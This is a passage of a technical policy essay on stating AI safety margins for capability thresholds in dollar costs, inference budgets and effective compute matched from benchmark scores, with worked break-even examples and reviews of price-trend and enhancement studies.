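Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord in August 2026 because MIRI had proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. He found that the scores of models from every release period levelled off as token budgets grew, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any budget. He concluded that these results slightly undermine the worry about a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, though a threshold should still account for gains from inference.

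His exchange rate doesn't support that conclusion. At 1.4, using 10,000 times the inference raises the model's effective compute to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same as Ord's formula gives, and the corrected rate of 1.16 raises it past 10²⁷. The reply depends entirely on the levelling off, which would keep a small model from making use of so much inference. That argument is reasonable for a single long answer, but weaker for tasks whose answers are easy to check, because Ruiloba Portilla didn't study repeated sampling, which seems to have the largest usable range.

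Ord (2025) had already softened his conclusion in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He repeats the example but says that regulators need not abandon compute thresholds, since models with more training compute can also benefit from inference and the most capable models will probably still be large. He recommends that regulators assess models with substantial inference budgets.

The evidence for a gain of three orders of magnitude (OOM) is thin, but a gain of about one is well within what researchers have measured on some tasks. This matters more for a 6x margin than for a treaty limit, because 6x is only 0.78 OOM. At the corrected GPQA rate, a user would need 8 times the tokens to cover that margin, which is a smaller increase than came with Claude's extended thinking.

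## Stating the margin in dollars

Using eight times the tokens may cost a user a few dollars on one question, but it would cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars over tens of millions of questions. Stating the gap in cost-equivalent dollars shows this difference, which a multiple of compute leaves out.

A margin stated in dollars can also include costs that have no FLOP count. Besides chips, a group trying to reach a capability threshold may need staff, data, a scaffold around the model and a way to check its answers. Anyone worried about the group can compare the total with the group's budget, which isn't possible with a margin of "6x".

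A dollar figure needs more detail than a ratio: the actor, the date, the number of tasks, and whether it is based on list prices or the underlying cost of the computing. Depending on these details, the same 6x gap can be $7 or $250 million.

### Paying once or paying for every task

A developer pays for training once, however many tasks the model is then used for. Someone who uses longer answers to make up for a smaller training run pays for the extra length on every task, and Epoch AI points out that serving more users does not spread that cost.

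Let D be the extra cost of training a larger model that reaches the threshold. Let g be the extra cost per task of reaching the same performance with the smaller model and more tokens, compared with running the larger one. After n tasks, the training route has cost D more in training and the inference route has cost n × g more in tokens. The two routes cost the same when

n = D / g

Inference is the cheaper route for fewer tasks than this, and training for more. Here is an example in which every input is an assumption:

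| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Cost of training the current model | $50 million |
| Gap to the threshold | 6x |
| Tokens per task | 100,000 |
| Price | $10 per million tokens |
| Exchange rate | 1.16 OOM of tokens per OOM of training |
| Training cost | Proportional to training compute |
| Price per token | Proportional to active parameters, which grow with the square root of training compute |

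A run six times as large costs $300 million, so D is $250 million. On the inference route, each task needs about 8 times as many tokens (6^1.16) and costs $8. The larger model still needs 100,000 tokens per task, but it has 2.45 times as many parameters (the square root of 6), so each task costs $2.45. That makes g about $5.55, and the routes break even near 45 million tasks.

By contrast, the gap is $7 for a customer who has one task and already has access to the current model, because the task would cost $1 at the ordinary budget and costs $8 at the larger one.

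| Actor | What closes the gap | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer choosing the size of its next run | A run 6x as large | $250 million |
| Customer with one task | 700,000 more tokens | $7 |
| Customer with 10,000 tasks | 700,000 more tokens for each | $70,000 |
| Group without access to the model | Its own $50 million run, then 800,000 tokens per task | $50 million, plus $8 per task |

For a threshold about weapons or cyberattacks, the second row usually matters most, because an attacker may need only one working plan. A developer that described such a margin as "$250 million" would be stating the cost of its own next model. The first row is more relevant to a threshold about automating research, where a company might want the system to do tens of millions of tasks. But a developer that has already paid for the current model and must train the larger one from scratch would pay $300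 million, which moves the break-even point to 54 million tasks.

The $7 figure is uncertain. At an exchange rate of 2, the longer answer costs $36 and the break-even point falls to about 7.5 million tasks. At 2.6, the highest rate estimated from Claude's extended thinking, the answer costs about $105. At all of these rates, the one-task gap is still far below the cost of a training run. But if the model's performance levels off before it reaches the threshold, no number of tokens will close the gap, and the $7 figure is meaningless.

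Expenses other than tokens can also be far larger than $7. If the customer must first spend $20,000 on a scaffold and a checker, the gap for one task is $20,007, but the break-even point of 45 million tasks hardly changes. For an actor with few tasks, the token bill is therefore a lower bound on the gap, and it is more useful to estimate the other expenses.

The formula also compares only two routes, although combining them is cheaper near the break-even point. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a rule for doing so. If α OOM of inference replace β OOM of training, total cost is lowest when training takes α/(α + β) of the budget. In the example, each OOM of training reduces the cost per task by 0.66 OOM (1.16 from using fewer tokens, minus 0.5 for the larger model's higher price). Training should then take 0.66/1.66 of the budget, or about 40 per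 cent.

For 45 million tasks, an actor starting from nothing would pay about $410 million by either of the original routes, but about $320 million with a model 2.6 times as large as the current one. Below about 9.5 million tasks, the cheapest option is to train nothing larger than the current model. An estimate of what a well-funded actor must spend should therefore use the cheapest combination, or it will overstate the margin.

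### List price and underlying cost

The $10 in the example is the price a customer pays, which can be far from what the computing costs. A developer running its own model, or a thief running stolen weights, pays for chips and electricity. If the underlying cost were $2 per million tokens, the developer's break-even point would rise from 45 million tasks to about 226 million, even though no model had changed.

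Mixing price and cost can also count training spending twice. Developers may set token prices partly to recover what they spent on training, so a bill at list price can already include some of D.

The assumption that a larger model costs more per token may also be wrong. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. If the larger model in the example also sold at $10 per million tokens, g would be $7 and the break-even point would be 36 million tasks.

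Even one model may have several prices. Zhu found three kinds of price for one model at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the first-party price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices charged by resellers. According to MINT Lab (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and charges twice as much for a mode that runs about 2.5 times faster. What an attacker would pay therefore also depends on how quickly they need the tokens.

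American firms actually paid an effective price of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026). At 68 cents, the 700,000 extra tokens in the example cost 48 cents. But the average covers cheap models as well as the best ones, and part of the recent fall probably came from a change in what firms bought, since frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September.

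Stating the margin in underlying cost instead of price makes it depend on accounting choices. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, the centre costs $8.5 billion a year. If the owner spreads it over three, the centre costs $13.6 billion a year, or 60 per cent more.

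An owner with idle chips has already paid the up-front cost and now pays only operating expenses, which are about 11 per cent of the five-year figure. If all of the $250 million were data-centre cost, such an owner could close the gap with about $26 million in new spending, though it would give up whatever else it might have earned from the chips. This may be the right figure for a government or a large company with spare capacity, and it is a tenth of what a tenant would report.

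### Per token, per task and per success

The last choice is what to divide the money by. For repeated attempts at a task,

Cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Two invented models show how far the three denominators can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $4 | $2 |
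| Success rate | 20% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $20 | $4 |

Model A costs a fifth as much as model B per token but five times as much per success. An attacker cares about successes, so a margin for misuse should normally be stated in dollars per success. That figure must also include the cost of checking each attempt. If a check costs $50, a success costs $270 with model A and $104 with model B, and the price of tokens hardly affects either total.

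The success rate cancels in the break-even formula because both routes reach the same performance, but it still affects what the actor pays per success. If the customer's $8 attempt succeeds half the time, a success costs $16 on average.

Published costs per task don't always include every failure. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of training agents for professional work, averages the cost over each task's completed trials and then over tasks. It leaves out trials that ended in a recorded execution error, and drops a task if no trial was completed. Those rules are reasonable for comparing models, but a user still pays for the tokens of a run that crashes.

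Tokens also differ in price. An agent that works in many steps resends the accumulated text to the model at each step, and providers charge less for input they have stored, or cached. In coding runs at low effort, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cached input made up 90 per cent of the tokens but only 27 per cent of the spending at list prices for the model Kimi K3. Output made up under 4 per cent of the tokens and 54 per cent of the spending. Pricing all the tokens at the output rate would overstate the bill about fifteenfold.

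The mix can even change which of two tasks is more expensive. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the cost order of two tasks can reverse at some ratio of input price to output price. Suppose one task reads a million tokens and writes 10,000, while another reads 100,000 and writes 100,000. With input at $1 per million tokens and output at $5, the first task costs $1.05 and the second $0.60. If the output price rises to $20, they cost $1.20 and $2.10. A provider's price change could reverse the order of two dangerous tasks in the same way.

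Real comparisons show similar gaps between savings in tokens and savings in dollars. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Epoch AI puts the fall in cost at only about 3x, which implies that each output token cost nearly three times as much. MINT Lab notes that Claude Opus 5's advertised "half the cost" refers to the cost per task in selected comparisons with Claude Fable 5, so it would be wrong to halve the price per token.

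### Why measured price trends disagree

Researchers have measured how fast AI prices fall, and their results differ by far more than their error bars. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies track the prices of different things.

Epoch AI compared the price per token of models with equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025 and found drops of more than tenfold. According to Zhu, the annual rates of decline in that work range from 9x to 900x, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI has since warned that the estimate doesn't account for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but generate many more tokens. It also considers the estimate unusually vulnerable to models tuned for benchmarks.

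*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available token price in archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. It fitted the cost of a run against score and date, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. At a fixed score, costs fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent interval 2.4x to 11.5x) and 11.7x on a mathematics test. On a software engineering test the estimate was 4.7x, but with only 13 data points the interval included a rise in cost.

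The rate of decline depended heavily on the score. Within GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest score band fell 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7x. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3x to 18x a year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times as much. The cost of reaching a threshold follows the rising trend until a model first reaches it, and the falling trend afterwards.

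Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a newer estimate in September 2026, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost per question of reaching a fixed score with the cheapest available model had fallen 13x a year since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at about 81 per cent accuracy fell from $0.30 in early 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The method assumes that users always switch to the cheapest model for each task, which few do.

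Zhu covered the whole market, whereas the other studies followed its lowest prices. The study joined 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated that the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Following the prices of individual models, without counting the arrival of better ones, gives a fall of only 7 per cent. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, because each model's token use was measured only once, in the summer of 2026.

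| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | A token, at equal performance | 9x to 900x | 1 to 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Emberson and Roodman | A question, at a fixed score with the cheapest model | 13x | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | 5x to 10x | 4 to 5 months |
| Zhu, constant capability | A token, across the market | 1.7x | 16 months |
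| Zhu, individual models | A token from the same model | 1.07x | 10 years |

The last row fits a customer who stays with one model. The second and third come closer to fitting an attacker who will use whatever is cheapest, though a benchmark score may be a poor guide to the cost of a dangerous task. Zhu's figure describes list prices in general, so it would not suit either case well.

### Evaluations that count money or human labour

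Few evaluators report dangerous capabilities directly against spending, but several use parts of this method. METR (2026) represents each AI agent and each human by a curve of score against expenditure. Expenditure can be money, time or tokens, but comparing an agent with a human requires a common unit, such as dollars. METR uses two such curves to derive an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a human and an AI cost the same for the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. Early results on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model were underwhelming.

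This curve is close to what a dollar margin needs, because a reader can pick an actor's budget and see what score it buys. A test at a single budget gives only one point on the curve. The method also shows that buying AI is one of several options. If an actor can hire an expert for $2,000, an AI that needs $50,000 of tokens adds little to the danger, even if it passes the threshold. For serious crimes, however, willing experts may be rare at any wage, so ordinary pay is a poor guide to what hiring one would cost.

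METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, uses a different unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert, so it measures difficulty, not the AI's running time or cost. Multiplying the hours by a wage gives the price of the human alternative, but not the cost of using the AI.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared models by the cost of running benchmarks. To find a comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ruled out American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left GPT-5.4 mini. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the DeepSeek model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent less expensive to 41 per cent more expensive. The relative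 cost of the two models varied threefold with the task, so a single figure for how much cheaper one model is would not carry over to a dangerous ability whose cost nobody has measured.

For cyberattacks, the unit is sometimes the token. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the older GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

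An attempt that uses the full limit costs $1,000 at the example's price of $10 per million tokens, or $68 at the 68 cents that American firms pay on average. The expert would cost $2,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. At either token price, the AI is cheaper only if it finishes the attack, and its cost per success would have to include all the attempts that stop halfway.

Some evaluations cost so much that the budget limits what evaluators can measure. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, according to Gundlach and colleagues. An evaluator who can afford only $30 per task can't observe what a richer actor would get for $3,000, so they should report the spending limit along with the score.

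### Objections to a price-based margin

Prices reflect commercial decisions, and a unit for safety arguably shouldn't depend on those decisions. If a provider halves its price to win customers, the dollar margin halves even though the model and the threshold are the same. Gundlach and colleagues had to drop models priced at zero, which were probably promotional offers, and whose dollar margin would have been zero. They also saw some old models become more expensive when cheaper providers stopped offering them.

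A lower price still matters to an actor who pays it. If an attack that cost $7,000 last year costs $700 today, more people can afford it, and a margin stated in FLOP would not show this. The objection is stronger for an actor who runs the model on its own chips, since a discount for customers doesn't change that actor's costs. The margin should therefore use underlying cost for such actors and list price only for customers.

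Prices can also fall without computing becoming cheaper. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* relays one explanation from Emberson and Roodman, that a developer can charge a premium while its model is the only one at a new level, and competition then removes the premium. They did not test it. On average across their benchmarks, prices fell by 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance was new and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

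At the faster rate, a price halves in about two months. A dollar margin is therefore likely to go out of date fastest just after the first model passes the threshold, when people will most want to rely on the margin.

Dating the dollar figure keeps readers from mistaking an old price for a current one, and reporting FLOP beside it lets them separate a change in price from a change in the model. For the customer in the example, assuming 100 billion active parameters, the entry could read "700,000 extra tokens, 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, $7 at an assumed list price of $10 per million tokens in October 2026." If the price halves next year, only the dollar figure falls, whereas both the dollar and FLOP figures fall if a better model needs half the tokens.

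Researchers can compare models without this commercial noise by using standard prices. *WorkFactory* gives some models of the same size class a common price, so cost differences within the class mainly reflect how many tokens the models use. Standard prices are useful for tracking a margin over time, but no actor pays them, so comparing the margin with a budget also requires actual prices.

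## Matching capability scores to compute

Capability-score matching starts from a system's measured score, which already reflects better algorithms, longer answers and any tools the tester provided, so nobody has to estimate those gains separately. It also doesn't require the system's FLOP count, which depends on records that usually only the developer holds, or its dollar cost, which depends on prices that can halve within months.

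The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score.
2. Collect that score for several models that came from one training recipe but used different amounts of compute, and fit a curve of score against the logarithm of training compute.
3. Test the new system in the same way and find its score on the curve.
4. Read off the compute at that point, which is the system's effective compute.

### Reading compute off a curve

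Test scores usually rise along an S-shaped curve as compute grows, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. The logistic curve has this shape. If P is the score as a fraction and C is training compute,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (log₁₀ C − x₀)))

where s is the steepness and x₀ is the logarithm of the compute at which models score 50 per cent. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = x₀ + ln(P / (1 − P)) / s

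*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) fits such a curve to HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. The curve has a steepness of 1.16 and passes 50 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A system that scores 70 per cent therefore has an effective compute of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the capability threshold is a score T on the same test, x₀ cancels out of the safety margin M:

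log₁₀ M = [ln(T / (1 − T)) − ln(P / (1 − P))] / s

The margin then depends only on the two scores and the steepness of the curve. On the HumanEval curve, scores of 50 and 71 per cent are 6x apart in effective compute. If the true steepness were a quarter lower, they would be 11x apart.

The HumanEval curve is an exception to the rule about using one recipe, because it includes models from several developers. Google's PaLM scored 26 per cent after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, but the curve assigns that score to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so PaLM's effective compute on this scale is a fifth of its actual compute. This is a fair comparison with the average recipe in the sample, but no developer could use the average recipe to plan a training run.

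Testing conditions can matter even more. Four papers reported GPT-4 scores on HumanEval ranging from 67 to 87 per cent, perhaps because they used different versions or prompts. On the curve, the lowest and highest scores correspond to 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a more than tenfold difference for nominally the same model. Evaluators should therefore test the new system and the reference models with the same prompts, tools and token budget.

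### Which score to use

Each kind of score has something to recommend it:

| Score | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Changes smoothly with compute, with no sudden jumps | Misses most gains from fine-tuning and tools |
| One benchmark | Can test the dangerous ability directly | Useful only over a limited range of ability |
| Weighted set of risk-relevant tasks | Covers several parts of a threat | Someone has to choose the weights |
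| Index over many benchmarks | Compares models years apart | Measures general ability |

A single benchmark can only distinguish models within a limited range of capability. This is a serious problem for a margin, because the model and the threshold may be far apart. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

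Ho and colleagues also checked how well different scores predict METR's time horizon. They fitted a line on about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. Their index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA Diamond explained 75 per cent and the median benchmark 62 per cent. FrontierMath explained 97 per cent, but only about ten models had both scores. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, did worse than guessing the average.

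This is good evidence that an index measures broad ability, but weaker evidence that it suits a specific threshold. The 38 benchmarks in the index include one cybersecurity test and none on biological weapons. A set of risk-relevant tasks seems a better basis for a margin, with an index as a check, as long as scores on the tasks are neither very low nor very high. Using several measures also shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares trends on four measures, including the time horizon. It uses the logarithm of the time horizon because progress then follows a roughly straight line.

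### The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement

The same method can measure a single improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it for techniques that developers or users apply after the initial training. The result is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Epoch AI later estimated for reasoning models. The team defines it in four steps:

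1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would reach this higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide, so that CEG = C′ / C.

Both C and C′ should be the least compute that reaches the given performance. Otherwise the comparison also measures how badly someone divided the compute between model size and data.

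Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running new experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG on those tests is at least 20.

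This comparison gives a lower bound, since a somewhat larger plain model might still have lost. Where a paper reported at least three sizes of plain model and a simple curve fitted them well, the team could invert the curve f and get an estimate:

CEG = f⁻¹(score with the enhancement) / C

The survey sorts enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
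|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for a chain of thought | More than 9 on several tests | None | 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80x |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200x |
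| Data | Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier tests, more than 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's summary of the same title gives the typical gain as 5 to 20x for less than 1 per cent of the training compute, though its main text gives a range of 5 to 30x. In one case, fine-tuning a checker on step-by-step feedback took about 0.001 per cent of the original training compute, but people first had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

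These gains are large compared with a 6x margin. If a developer measures a 6x margin on a model without enhancements, an enhancement worth 5x reduces the margin to 1.2x, and one worth 20x puts the system well past the threshold. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing models with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a safety buffer for enhancements that nobody has found yet.

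### Why the gain varies by task

An enhancement may simply suit one task better than another. Toolformer gained nothing in translation, even though it had access to a translator. But a CEG also depends on how much ordinary training improves the score. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

log₁₀ CEG = points gained from the enhancement / points gained per tenfold training compute

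Step-by-step feedback, for example, improved a mathematics score by about 8 points. On the same test, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same 8-point improvement would have had a CEG of 69. A high CEG can mean that an enhancement raises scores a lot or that extra training compute raises them very little.

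Compute estimates for the same model can differ widely between tests. Using straight-line fits, Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva's fine-tuning was equivalent to 5x the training compute on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1,700x on MATH, a harder test. When Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimates became 6x and 1.2 million. The team considers some of these figures implausibly high and suspects that a straight line is the wrong fit, but even its more cautious bounds differ more than tenfold between tests.

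A poor baseline can also distort the estimate. The first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting used PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is and inflated the CEG. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, the gain fell from more than 9x to between 1.2x and 2x on seven tests. The result on an eighth test, 0.05, was meaningless because the larger plain model had scored worse than the smaller one.

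Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the whole set informative, which seems right. The survey makes a strong case that elicitation can use up a 6x margin, but its figures come from models of 2020 to 2023 and cannot replace a measurement on the dangerous task. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for reasoning models has much the same limitation.

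The measure is undefined for some tasks. An agent with web access can book a flight, but a bare language model of any size cannot, so no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another in such cases. This gives a usable margin if the reference recipe includes a fixed agent design, which a developer would have to specify.

### Combining and forecasting gains

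If someone steals a model or its developer publishes the weights, outsiders can keep adding enhancements for years. In a study for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to forecast the total gain from these enhancements. They could not simply multiply the separate gains, because many enhancements do the same job.

Within each kind of enhancement, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. They put showing the model a few solved examples at 26x and chain of thought at 3x. With a power of 0.5, the two together are worth 26 × 3^0.5, or 45x. To combine the five kinds, they sorted the totals from the largest, G₀, to the smallest, G₄, and used

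Total gain = G₀ × G₁^q × G₂^(q²) × G₃^(q³) × G₄^(q⁴)

with q = 0.6. For late 2023, their table gives totals of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula combines into about 45,000x. With q = 0.3 the result is about 1,200x, and with q = 0.8 it is 2.4 million.

The choice of q therefore largely determines the answer, and Lifland and colleagues chose it partly by intuition. Their estimate of the trend, about 1 OOM a year, is somewhat less sensitive to q, ranging from 0.6 to 1.6 OOM across the values they considered defensible. At those rates, elicitation alone would use up a 6x margin in 6 to 16 months. At Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year, it would take about 20 months.

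The higher estimate is partly due to the forecast letting enhancements use more inference compute, up to 100 times the original amount. The total also looks too large. Lifland and colleagues argue that no enhancement could in practice make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the gain on that task below 10,000x. It is hard to see why an average task should allow 45,000x. They published the work as a rough draft, asked readers not to take the trend too seriously, and recommended that later studies forecast performance itself over long periods. Their most useful proposal for a safety margin is an experiment that tests combinations of enhancements on a fixed base model.

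### One scale from many benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to match scores to compute without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others. One component, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

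Within each family, the main component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute. This makes it possible to choose one family as the reference and ask how much compute it would need to match any other model:

log C(equivalent) = (S − b) / w

Here S is the model's predicted ability on a chosen task, calculated from the three components, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the reference family's line. Ruan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 as the reference, so they could express the capability of even GPT-4, whose training compute is secret, in "Llama 2 FLOP". This is effective compute with a named reference recipe, although the line is fitted to only three sizes of Llama 2.

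The weights in S depend on the task. Programming scores count heavily for agent tasks, so a model that is good at code has more Llama 2 FLOP for those tasks than for tasks that depend mainly on general knowledge. Anyone stating a margin in this unit therefore has to specify the task as well as the reference family.

The method can also help forecast where the threshold lies, which is the hardest part of setting a margin. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks where scores seem to jump suddenly, such as unscrambling words, they often predicted where performance would rise sharply, even when the smaller models did only slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them months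 later against 20 new models, with good results.

A near-zero score on a dangerous task may thus be less of an obstacle than it appears, if other benchmarks rise before it does. But the method has to learn the link between those benchmarks and the task from models that have at least begun to succeed at it. The method worked for tasks like three-digit subtraction, but that doesn't show it works as well for planning an attack.

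The index of Ho and colleagues uses a related model. For each AI model m and benchmark b,

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 can have a place on one scale even if nobody gave them the same tests.

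The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. Training compute F comes in only afterwards:

C_m = k × ln F + b

The constant b represents the quality of the training recipe. If the recipe stays fixed, a capability gap of Δ is a compute ratio of e^(Δ/k). The slope k averages 0.168 across three generations of Llama models, so a 6x compute margin corresponds to a capability gap of 0.30. GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-4.5 (2.09) differ by 0.32, which is 6.7x at the average slope, 5.0x at the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, and 14x at the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. The same gap could therefore fall short of a 6x requirement or far exceed it, depending on which Llama generation is the reference.

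Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now combines item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams, with a Bayesian model that estimates uncertainty. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that absolute scores have no meaning and that these anchors may change as new models and benchmarks arrive, so any report of a gap in points should include the date of the edition used.

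*Epoch AI*, a third-party profile of the organisation, reports that Anthropic has built an internal version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If so, a reader cannot use Epoch AI's trend to convert a difference between two of Anthropic's scores into compute.

### What a five-point gap is worth

Suppose a developer's model is 5 points below the level at which it expects a dangerous ability. To convert this into compute, assume that the frontier of the index rises 15 points a year, that training compute grows 5x a year, and that the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, effective compute grows by 5 × a. Five points are a third of a year's progress, so

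Margin = (5 × a)^(5/15)

The result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress the developer uses:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | A 5-point gap | Points in a 6x margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 2.5x | 9.9 |
| 6x | 30x | 3.1x | 7.9 |
| 16x | 80x | 4.3x | 6.1 |
| 60x | 300x | 6.7x | 4.7 |

If a policy required a margin of 6x, the same model would fail in the first three rows and pass in the last. The developer passes by assuming that algorithms improve faster, even though faster improvement seems worse for safety. This happens because 5 points represent four months of frontier progress in every row, and faster growth adds more effective compute in those four months. A developer that converts points into compute should therefore also state the margin in months.

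The lower rows are harder to justify for a model at the frontier, because 16x and 60x are catch-up rates. The 3x and 6x estimates fit better and put the gap at about 2.5x to 3.1x.

The Llama slopes offer a rough check. Ho and colleagues put the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97, and GPT-5 at 2.65. If GPT-5 is 20 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 5 points equal 0.17 to 0.21 on the original scale. With slopes between 0.12 and 0.20, that is equivalent to 2.3x to 5.8x more compute, and the average slope gives 2.7x to 3.5x. This result is close to 3.1x partly because Ho and colleagues used the same average slope to derive their 6x estimate of algorithmic progress.

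Uncertainty in the scores adds to this. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90 per cent interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If effective compute grows 30x a year, the ends of that interval differ by 2x in effective compute. The ends of o1-mini's interval differ by about 3x, which is as large as the margin in the example.

The assumption of a straight line may also be wrong. Epoch AI says that a 10-point increase should be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but that other quantities need not be linear in it. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend around April 2024, when progress at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If effective compute grew 30x a year throughout, a gap of 0.21 units corresponded to a 7.6x difference in effective compute before the break and a 2.8x difference after it.

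Alternatively, effective compute itself may have begun to grow faster, as developers found better ways to train and use reasoning models. In that case, the conversion factor could have stayed the same. A developer cannot distinguish between these explanations from the index alone and would need a series of models built with the same recipe.

### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

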